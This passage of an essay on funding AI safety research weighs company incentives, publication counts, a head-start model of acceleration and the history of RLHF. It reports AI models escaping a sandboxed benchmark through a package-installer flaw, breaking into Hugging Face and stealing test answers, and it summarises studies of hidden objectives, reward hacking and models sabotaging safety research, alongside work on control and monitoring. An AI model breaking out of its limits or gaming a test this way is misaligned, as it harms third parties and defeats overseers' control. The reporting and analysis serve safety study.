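Companies' past work also helps us judge what they will do. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a large collection of preprints for papers with safety-related titles and a first author at one of the three. They assigned each paper to the research area it fitted best. They also considered the companies' incentives to work in each area, and used both kinds of evidence to predict what would happen over the next few years.

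| Research area | Papers | Share | Commercial incentives | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes products more helpful and less offensive | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Attracts technical staff; may help meet rules on explaining decisions | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Opens high-stakes markets | Stays high |
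| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Help to satisfy regulators | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Weak until models misbehave; limits may reduce usefulness | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Makes products more reliable | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Weak, because any benefit is distant | Lags |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law and safety regulation | Grows somewhat |
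| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Weak; results may cause alarm or legal trouble | Lags |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is unclear | Lags |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | May allow companies to use riskier models | Grows somewhat |

The four largest areas made up 86% of the papers. Companies had business reasons to work on all four, which fits the waste argument. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought that its history and values might explain this better than commercial incentives.

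They expected three areas to make slow progress without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. One was *model organisms of misalignment*, named after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Researchers deliberately build a model with a fault such as deceptiveness to learn how the fault works and which safety methods remove it. Another was multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. It was expected to progress slowly because it is hard to say which developer is at fault when several systems cause an accident together. The third, *safety by design*, looks for alternatives to today's AI systems that would be safer from the start, such as systems with a mathematical proof that they stay below a certain level of risk. Nelson's argument about distant and uncertain benefits applies most directly to this area.

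Delaney and colleagues didn't expect research on *control* to lag, even though the companies had published nothing on it. Researchers in this area try to prevent a model from doing damage even if it has aims its developers don't want, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes. A reader asked why they hadn't expected control to lag, since companies seemed to have little incentive to pursue it. They reasoned in the paper that control was compatible with companies' interests, and that companies would probably take it up if outsiders first showed that it worked. On this view, outside research can create commercial demand for a kind of safety work, which makes further outside research on it less necessary.

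The counts leave out any work the companies did without publishing a paper, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A method for resisting attacks may work less well once attackers can read about it, so Delaney and colleagues thought the count of 10 papers probably overstated how neglected robustness was. The analysis of incentives also leaves out the values of staff and managers. All three companies began with a stated concern about the risks of AI, and some employees may do safety research that makes no commercial sense.

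The search also missed some published work. Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, estimated that it missed about half of the team's output. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website, and that adding only those papers would be unfair to the other companies. In *IAPS*, a forum thread about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) added that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality. Given these gaps, finding few papers in an area is only weak evidence that companies don't work in it, though finding many is good evidence that they do.

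Companies may also work on a topic without doing the part that matters most for safety. Delaney and colleagues warned that a company has reason to design safety tests that its own models can pass. They recommended that governments and philanthropists support independent testing however much companies spend on it. The waste argument doesn't apply here, because the company would produce an easier test.

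*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and a wider range of topics. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with training and testing models before release, while research on bias came to be done mainly at universities.

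Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for high-risk uses and problems that arise after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, the companies published 24 and the universities 28. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy's share of research was about twice as large at the companies as at the universities, while misinformation's share was only about a third as large. This is roughly what one would expect if companies favour problems that annoy paying customers over harms to other people.

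These figures are not a complete record of what companies do. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderating and filtering what a model produces, yet every major chatbot company filters its products. Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that companies were publishing less, especially Google DeepMind after 2023, perhaps to avoid helping competitors. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, and their data lacked the full record for an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. The study's more reliable lesson is that companies have the best data on how their products cause harm and a legal incentive not to publish it.

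### How the predictions turned out

Nobody appears to have repeated these counts for all of 2025 and 2026, so the predictions can only be checked against individual publications. The prediction about model organisms seems to have been wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. Later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research. OpenAI trained models on bad advice about one subject to study why they then behaved badly on others, following up a discovery that outside researchers had published a few months earlier.

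Delaney and colleagues allowed for part of this, since Anthropic had pioneered the approach and might continue it against its commercial interests. But OpenAI's work suggests that the incentives had also changed. A company that has seen its own models misbehave has an obvious use for research into the causes, despite the risk of bad publicity.

The evidence on multi-agent safety is mixed. Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that very capable AI might first appear as a group of cooperating agents, and that safety research should prepare for this. The company's contribution to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call suggests that it is interested in the subject but isn't covering it fully itself.

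Safety by design seems to have lagged as predicted. The overview of Anthropic's *Alignment* team describes training, testing and overseeing Claude, the company's existing family of models, and does not mention building a different kind of AI. Most of the visible work on alternatives has come from outside the companies. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

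Research on control grew as expected, and events followed the order Delaney and colleagues had described. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had developed the main ideas by the end of 2023. Companies then began to study how to monitor models they couldn't fully trust, and by late 2026 OpenAI was monitoring such models throughout its own operations. Companies might eventually have worked out the same ideas, but because Redwood did the work early, the methods were ready when they were needed.

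Of the three areas that were predicted to lag, one clearly didn't, one partly did and one apparently did. The forecast was most accurate where the benefit was furthest away, and least accurate where the companies' incentives depended on how their models would behave, which nobody could know in 2024.

### The Hugging Face incident

Commercial demand can also change within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. To see the full extent of their abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and turned off the safeguards used in its products. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they found an unknown flaw in a program for installing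 software packages and used it to get online. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and contacted the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered the attack the first real case of an AI escaping human control in a way researchers had long feared.

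The incident gave OpenAI several business reasons to spend more on safety. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) recounted in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general opened inquiries. OpenAI had first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That gave it a reason to want alignment research as well as better security.

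OpenAI introduced strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it paused some training of its most advanced models. Its new monitoring also required more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. By November, the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

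Most of the 20% pays for running monitors rather than for research into better ones. But the expense creates a strong demand for research that would make monitoring cheaper. If the overhead applied to all of a company's computing, a method that cut it from 20% to 10% would let the company do about 9% more work on the same machines (1.2 ÷ 1.1). A funder could now reasonably expect OpenAI to look for such a method itself, but would have had much less reason to expect this in June 2026.

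It is harder to say how much of the change the incident caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the new safeguards: early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the company's own threshold for critical cyber abilities. OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards because of Astra even without the July incident. Not every reported change strengthened safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in the month of the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

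Other companies reacted at different speeds. In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause training. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A funder who judged demand by one company's reaction would have been wrong about the others for several months.

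Such rapid changes make long grants risky, because a company may suddenly start doing the same work with far more money. But they can also make earlier grants more valuable. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved, and both groups had spent years building their expertise while companies had less need of it. A funder who waits for clear commercial demand before deciding what is neglected will miss the chance to prepare researchers for it.

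### A change of direction in interpretability

In Delaney and colleagues' data, companies appeared to be doing plenty of interpretability research, but such data can conceal a large change in what the research aims to do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described such a change at Anthropic in December 2026. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

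Lindsey argued that it had become more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable check. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what they had been "thinking" at the time.

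Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described in December 2025 how the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring the results. Two of the three companies in the 2024 study had therefore moved away from the most ambitious form of interpretability, even as the need for some kinds of interpretability grew. A funder who looked only at the broad topic would see more commercial demand and might withdraw, even though less long-term work might now be getting done.

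The pattern resembles the one in cancer research, where companies preferred projects that gave results quickly. But Anthropic's reasons were about urgent safety needs, and its team was still doing basic science. *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders in June. If Anthropic's researchers gave less attention to the goal of full understanding because it would take too long to produce results, a more patient outside funder has a good opportunity to support that work. If they did so because the approach doesn't work, the funder would be paying for research that is neglected for a good reason.

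## How do the two effects combine in the value of a grant?

After estimating how much a project would speed up AI and how soon a company would have done the same work, a funder still has to combine the two estimates. The simple model below illustrates how to do this. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result.

acceleration caused = *a* × *H*

*H* is the head start in years, and *a* is the days of AI progress gained for each year the result is available early. If a technique makes AI progress 1% faster for as long as companies use it, they gain 1% of a year every year, so *a* is about 3.7 days. A grant that brings the technique forward by two years would put AI about a week ahead of where it would otherwise have been. After those two years, companies would have had the technique even without the grant, so progress runs at the same speed either way and the lead stops growing.

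Commercial demand tends to raise *a*, because companies want techniques that improve their models. It also tends to shorten *H*, because companies start sooner on work they want. More demand can therefore increase or decrease acceleration, as three invented projects show.

| Project | *a* (days per year) | *H* (years) | Acceleration (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of how neural networks form goals, which no company wants | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
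| A method for checking long AI-written reports, which would be useful but which no company has noticed | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A method for following long instructions, which is already on a product team's plan | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

The checking method does the most harm. Companies will adopt it as soon as they see it, and without the grant they would have taken two more years to think of it. The instruction method would help them five times as much, but they were about to have it anyway.

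A funder who avoids whatever companies are already working on would reject the instruction method and might well fund the checking method, which causes four times as much acceleration. The funder would be safer asking companies what they would pay for if someone offered it, though companies may not recognise the value of an idea until they see it working.

One alignment researcher has made a similar comparison without numbers, arguing that unusual research is unlikely to bring advanced AI closer, but may bring it much closer if it does. Mainstream research, in this view, is more likely to bring it closer, but only by a little, because someone else would probably have had the same idea within months or years. The researcher advised people doing either kind of research to be careful about what they publish.

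*H* is uncertain, and its most likely value can be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the product team will finish the instruction method on schedule, a tenth of a year after the grant would have produced it, and a 10% chance that the company will cancel the plan and nobody will return to the idea for five years. The average head start is then 0.59 years, and the expected acceleration is about 12 days instead of 2. This makes the project, which looked nearly harmless, the worst of the three.

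In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but an engineer designing a nuclear reactor should consider the same chance of killing a million. A funder who is almost sure that a company will do the work should still allow for the possibility that it won't.

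### When does more demand mean less acceleration?

Acceleration falls as demand rises only if *H* shrinks by a larger factor than *a* grows. If extra demand doubles *a*, for example, acceleration falls only if *H* drops by more than half. The checking method's *a* is 40 times the theory's and its *H* is a fifth as long, so its acceleration is eight times as great. The instruction method's *a* is five times the checking method's, but its *H* is a twentieth as long, so its acceleration is a quarter as great.

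The same pattern appears if demand, *d*, varies smoothly. Let *a* be proportional to demand, and let every extra million dollars of demand cut the head start by the same percentage:

*a* = *c* × *d*

*H* = *H*₀ × e^(−*kd*)

acceleration = *c* × *H*₀ × *d* × e^(−*kd*)

*H*₀ is the head start when no company wants the work, *c* converts demand (*d*) into days of progress per year, and *k* measures how quickly demand shortens the head start. The slope of the acceleration curve is *c* × *H*₀ × e^(−*kd*) × (1 − *kd*). It is positive while *d* is less than 1/*k* and negative afterwards, so acceleration peaks at *d* = 1/*k*, where the head start is 37% of *H*₀.

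If demand is measured in millions of dollars and *H*₀ is 10 years, *c* is 2 and *k* is 0.5, the acceleration a grant causes peaks at about 15 days, when demand is $2 million. It is about 8 days at $500,000 and about 3 days at $8 million. Below the peak, more demand makes a grant more harmful. A funder can therefore argue that a grant would do little to speed up work companies already want, but only if demand for that work is well past the peak.

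This result depends on the head start shrinking fast enough when demand is high. An equally plausible formula is *H* = *H*₀ ÷ (1 + *kd*). With the same numbers, the acceleration at $8 million of demand is then 32 days instead of 3, and it keeps rising towards 40 days as demand grows.

Nobody appears to have measured which curve better fits AI research. Head starts may shrink slowly in some cases, either because several companies want a method but each waits for another to pay for it, or because some experiments take a year no matter how much a company spends on them.

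The head start may also have a minimum. If a company always needs at least a tenth of a year to reproduce a result, *H* eventually stops falling while *a* continues to rise. A discovery that made AI progress 50% faster would then add about 18 days, even if a company was working on the same thing. This is unlikely to matter for most safety research, but a funder still can't dismiss a very large capability effect just because the head start is short.

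### The safety benefit shrinks too

A grant's safety benefit depends on the head start for the same reason that its acceleration does. A lie detector that arrives in March instead of September makes models safer for six months, not for ever. Let *s* be the safety progress gained for each year that a result is available early. In Christiano's formula, with *X* now the safety progress that makes up for one day of acceleration, the value of a grant becomes:

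value = *H* × (*s* − *X* × *a*)

The part in brackets determines whether the grant is good or harmful, and *H* determines only by how much. For example, if *s* is 30, *a* is 20 and *X* is 2, the bracket comes to −10. The grant is then worth −50 with a head start of five years, −1 with a tenth of a year, and nothing with no head start. Learning that industry would do the work anyway makes a harmful grant less harmful, but it can't make a harmful grant good or a good grant harmful.

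The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reached much the same conclusion about jobs. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) describes two people who reason that someone else would take a job if they didn't. One therefore ignores the harm they would do in a questionable part of finance, and the other ignores the good they would do at an effective charity. Both are mistaken, because being replaceable only makes their true impact smaller than it looks.

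Work that the market wants may add little acceleration because industry would do it anyway, but in that case it also adds little safety. Suppose that each of the three projects in the table produces 10 units of safety progress for every year that its results are early. The theory then produces 100 units and adds one day of acceleration, the checking method produces 20 units and adds eight days, and the instruction method produces one unit and adds two days.

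The instruction method causes the most acceleration per unit of safety, at two days, compared with 0.4 days for the checking method and 0.01 for the theory. The head start cancels out of this comparison, leaving *a* ÷ *s*. A funder who wants the most safety for the least acceleration should look for projects where *a* ÷ *s* is low, and commercial demand doesn't measure this ratio.

A head start matters more once the funder considers what else the money could do. Let *m* be the safety progress that the same money would produce in its best alternative use. A grant is then worth making only if:

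*H* × (*s* − *X* × *a*) > *m*

If *s* is 30, *a* is 4 and *X* is 2, a grant produces a net 22 units for each year of head start. If the money would produce 11 units elsewhere, the head start has to be longer than six months for the grant to do better. When the bracket is negative, no head start is long enough. The waste argument belongs in this comparison, where it can show that a safe and useful project isn't worth the money, but it has no bearing on whether the project is harmful.

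The model leaves out what a company does with any money the grant saves it. It also assumes that a lead in AI progress lasts, which Christiano doubts. If safety researchers hold back a useful technique, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress may be faster and more abrupt when they notice. Christiano expects this to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. By the same reasoning, if three quarters of an eight-day lead later disappeared, the grant would have brought advanced AI forward by only two days.

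The lead could grow instead. A successful product may persuade rivals and investors to put money into AI that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere, and they may keep investing after the head start is over. Assuming a lasting lead is a reasonable middle position, but a funder should be less comfortable with it for work that could lead to a popular product.

### When safety researchers gain more time than companies

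So far, we have used the same head start for the safety benefit and the acceleration. Their head starts will often differ, because companies and safety researchers may not be able to use a result at the same time.

Imagine that a grant produces a result in 2017. Safety researchers start using it at once. Companies have no use for it until 2021, when their models become good enough, and would have developed it themselves by 2022. Safety researchers gain five years, but products gain only one. The value of the grant is now:

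value = *s* × (safety head start) − *X* × *a* × (product head start)

If *s* is 10, *a* is 20 and *X* is 2, the grant is worth 50 − 40 = 10. If the two head starts were the same length, the same values of *s*, *a* and *X* would make the grant harmful, whether that length was one year or five. A difference in head starts can therefore make a grant good even though its acceleration outweighs its safety benefit in any year when both companies and safety researchers are using the result. Here, leaving aside other uses of the money, the grant is worth making if the safety head start is more than four times as long as the product head start.

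Timing can also work against a grant. Some methods improve today's products but won't help with safety until models are much more capable. For example, a grant might produce such a method in 2027 when companies would otherwise have developed it in 2028. If companies use it immediately but safety researchers can't use it until 2030, the grant improves products a year earlier without helping safety, because the method would have existed by 2030 anyway.

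It therefore matters whether safety researchers have follow-up work that they could begin as soon as they had the result, and how long it will be before companies can make money from the result. Current demand gives a funder some information about when companies could make money, but none about whether safety researchers have follow-up work ready.

The researcher who compared unusual and mainstream work offered another toy model, this one about the value of extra years for safety researchers. It was a reply to people who justify advancing capabilities by the alignment progress they make along the way. In the model, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can work in parallel on 900 of those, which divide into five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that extra staff can't speed up, such as developing new concepts for thinking about minds.

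If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers get all 900 years of the parallel work in exchange. No fixed value of *X* is right here, because losing time does little harm until the spare time runs out, and then it is fatal.

However, few individual grants could bring advanced AI forward by two years. If the spare time is equally likely to be any length from zero to ten years, an acceleration of eight days has about a 0.2% chance of using it all up. That risk may still be too high if failure would be a catastrophe, but a funder can compare it with the benefit.

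The toy model also gives a reason to value long head starts. A grant that lets researchers begin one of the 25-year pieces two years sooner, but loses them eight days, gives them nearly two more years to finish it. The researcher complained that most work that speeds up AI helps only with the parallel pieces, which don't hold the field back. If so, a funder should ask what the early result would allow researchers to begin, and shouldn't count every year of head start equally.

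### Was RLHF either neutral or harmful?

Christiano has defended early research on RLHF partly on the grounds that the more commercially important the technique became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it. In an online discussion of that defence, a critic used this point against him, arguing that his work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it would then have advanced capabilities.

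Christiano rejected both conclusions. He argued that the work wasn't neutral even if others would have done it, because doing things sooner and differently matters. He thought most contributions to science and engineering matter mainly because they make something happen sooner. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models had no effect on the arrival of advanced AI either, since people would have done it anyway for other purposes. And if nobody else would have developed RLHF, he thought its negative effect on capabilities still had to be weighed against its benefits, since most things have some negative effects.

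The reply about timing is correct, but it doesn't show that the work was good. If RLHF helped safety by arriving sooner, its earlier arrival also affected capabilities. Christiano's own comparison makes this clear, since nobody would defend scaling up language models as safe by saying that it only happened sooner than it otherwise would have.

Christiano was also right that we need to weigh the harm against the benefit. Neither the critic's second conclusion nor the best defence of the funding rule shows that the harm is larger.

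A second critic raised a harder problem, which is that researchers can't assume they made their work happen much sooner when they count its benefits and only slightly sooner when they count its harm, unless they can explain the difference. This critic had argued for about two years with people working on RLHF, and recalled that they defended its value by saying the work might well not happen without them.

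Christiano's explanation was that companies were always going to develop RLHF at some point, but the early researchers worked on it before it was commercially important. Safety researchers could then start on the next problem without waiting for companies to develop RLHF. The same thing happens in the 2017 example, where safety researchers gain five years and products gain one.

Whether the defence succeeds then depends on how researchers could use the extra years. The argument against the work's impact that Christiano found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. In the 2017 example, if the follow-up work had been impossible until 2020, the safety head start would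 have been two years instead of five, and the value of the grant would have fallen from 10 to −20.

Christiano also argues that early researchers may steer others towards a cleaner and more flexible method, where companies would have settled for a hack that gave them no way to adjust what they were training the model to do. That difference could last long after the head start ends. If the better method produced half a unit of extra safety progress a year for 20 years, it would be worth 10 units even with no head start. But a cleaner method might also be more useful for building capable models, so a lasting difference in quality can add to the harm.

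Another participant suggested, more mildly, that safety researchers could leave RLHF to companies, which had to work it out to sell their products, and concentrate on problems that RLHF doesn't solve. This avoids the dilemma because it holds even if RLHF is useful and harmless, as long as the researchers had something better to do. The case for it is strongest when the safety head start is short.

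### Does "someone else would do it" excuse the harm?

In the model, a grant's value is the difference it makes. This looks like a convenient excuse to some people, because it lets funders contribute to something harmful as long as a company would otherwise do it.

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country didn't do such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find this argument very hard to refute, even though a hired killer could use it too.

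Glover's most promising answer was to look for consequences that the scientist had overlooked. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among other scientists. Grants have similar side effects, since a respected funder can make a topic attractive to students and other funders. But Glover accepted that side effects don't always make refusing the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by taking the job.

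Glover also considered a principle taken from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may enter the world but not through him. A funder who followed it strictly would refuse to contribute to any acceleration, whatever companies were going to do. Glover objected that avoiding wrongdoing oneself may harm other people. If a funder refused a grant for this reason, other people would lose its safety benefit.

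Parfit accepted the reasoning behind the waste argument. If I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and someone else will certainly save the life if I don't, I should save the arm. But Parfit thought harm could be different. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other did. Yet it seems absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, noted that this part of Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about such cases.

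Parfit later withdrew the answer. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he held that if we judge only by what actually happened, the two killers acted wrongly together, but neither did so individually. Each may still deserve blame for what they intended or had reason to expect. If they agreed on the plan beforehand, each also did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot.

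This matters when the "someone else" is another funder. Suppose two foundations are each willing to pay for the checking method, and companies are two years behind. Each foundation can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, because the other would pay, yet together they cause all eight days of acceleration. They can avoid this by talking before either decides. Talking is much less likely to work with a company that already plans to do the research for its own reasons.

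People also disagree about whether to judge individuals or groups in debates about careers. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that an altruist may do good by taking a highly paid Wall Street job and giving away much of the salary, since somebody else would otherwise take the job. A critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre replied that all the people involved in packaging mortgages for sale could not together undo the harm they had done, even if they gave away all the money they had ever made. Both could be right, because MacAskill's claim is about one extra person and the critic's is about the whole industry.

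Glover had a clearer answer to a different excuse, that a contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice one missing bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. A funder should likewise count one day of acceleration as a harm, since a hundred grants that each caused a day's acceleration would bring advanced AI more than three months closer.

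## What did early work on human feedback change?

People on both sides of the argument about acceleration use RLHF as their main example. Safety researchers developed it when companies had little use for it, and a few years later it helped produce ChatGPT. RLHF's developers and their critics have roughly estimated how much it sped up AI. OpenAI's staff have since described how they built ChatGPT, so we can check some of each side's evidence.

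### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Someone who typed a question into GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might get more questions back, because questions often come in lists. RLHF trains the model to give answers that people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

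1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for it.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them. A separate *reward model* learns to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

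The reward model saves human labour, because once it has learned from some thousands of judgements it can score millions of answers by itself. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and for any two answers A and B it predicts:

chance that a person prefers A = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

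A language model that pursued the score alone would soon find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it started:

training reward = *r* − *β* × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer at the start)

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

### From a blog post to ChatGPT

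Computer scientists were publishing methods for learning from human preferences by 2012. Christiano began writing about the topic in 2015 because of safety concerns. He thought that the simplest plausible ways to align advanced AI would have people evaluate what a system does, and that good evaluations would be expensive. In *Efficient feedback*, an early post on Arbital, he suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and then using it to train the system, which is the central idea of RLHF. He wrote that the cost of human feedback was already holding back experiments on controlling AI.

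Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought learning from human feedback was impractical. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind responded with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Collecting 5,000 judgements took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A simulated robot trained this way learned to do a backflip more elegantly than one trained with a scoring rule that the researchers had spent two hours writing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* presented the project as typical of its safety team's work and as a step towards safe AI.

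Human feedback was harder to apply to language. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on an older kind of language model, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which applied RLHF to GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a chosen style. People preferred its continuations to those of the model without this training 86% of the time. Summaries needed 60,000 comparisons and were less impressive. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and people did not prefer its summaries to the first three sentences of the article.

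Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members began to apply it to the models OpenAI was selling. Christiano left at the start of 2021. The product work led to InstructGPT, which made a large difference to customers. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to answer only from a given text.

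InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests of reading and translation, although the researchers could recover most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF made the model much more useful, but not more capable by the measures Hendrycks recommends.

OpenAI finished training a stronger model, GPT-3.5, in early 2022. Manke reported for the University of California that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the reinforcement learning team that turned it into ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users about two months later, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

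### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended the early work in an online essay in early 2023. He argued that safety researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also have to learn from an expensive human judge. And few people will worry about how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it.

On the harm, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that companies could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers, and could fix many of the obvious problems with cruder tricks. As RLHF came to matter more, he thought, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it.

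In terms of the head-start model, he was saying that *a* was small early on and *H* was small later. Even if both are true, the harm in between could be considerable, so the argument depends on how quickly other companies would have reacted.

In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. Both cover his work on training early language models as well as RLHF, and he thinks the language model work is the better target for criticism.

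Christiano's main concession was that much of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100.

### Habryka's case

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a barrier to selling AI. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their developers couldn't stop them from saying offensive or embarrassing things. Writing enough example conversations to prevent this would have been slow and would have given developers less control than RLHF does. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

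Habryka also denied that others were about to develop RLHF. He wrote that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

DeepMind, the obvious possible exception, wasn't an unconnected lab either. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had moved there from OpenAI.

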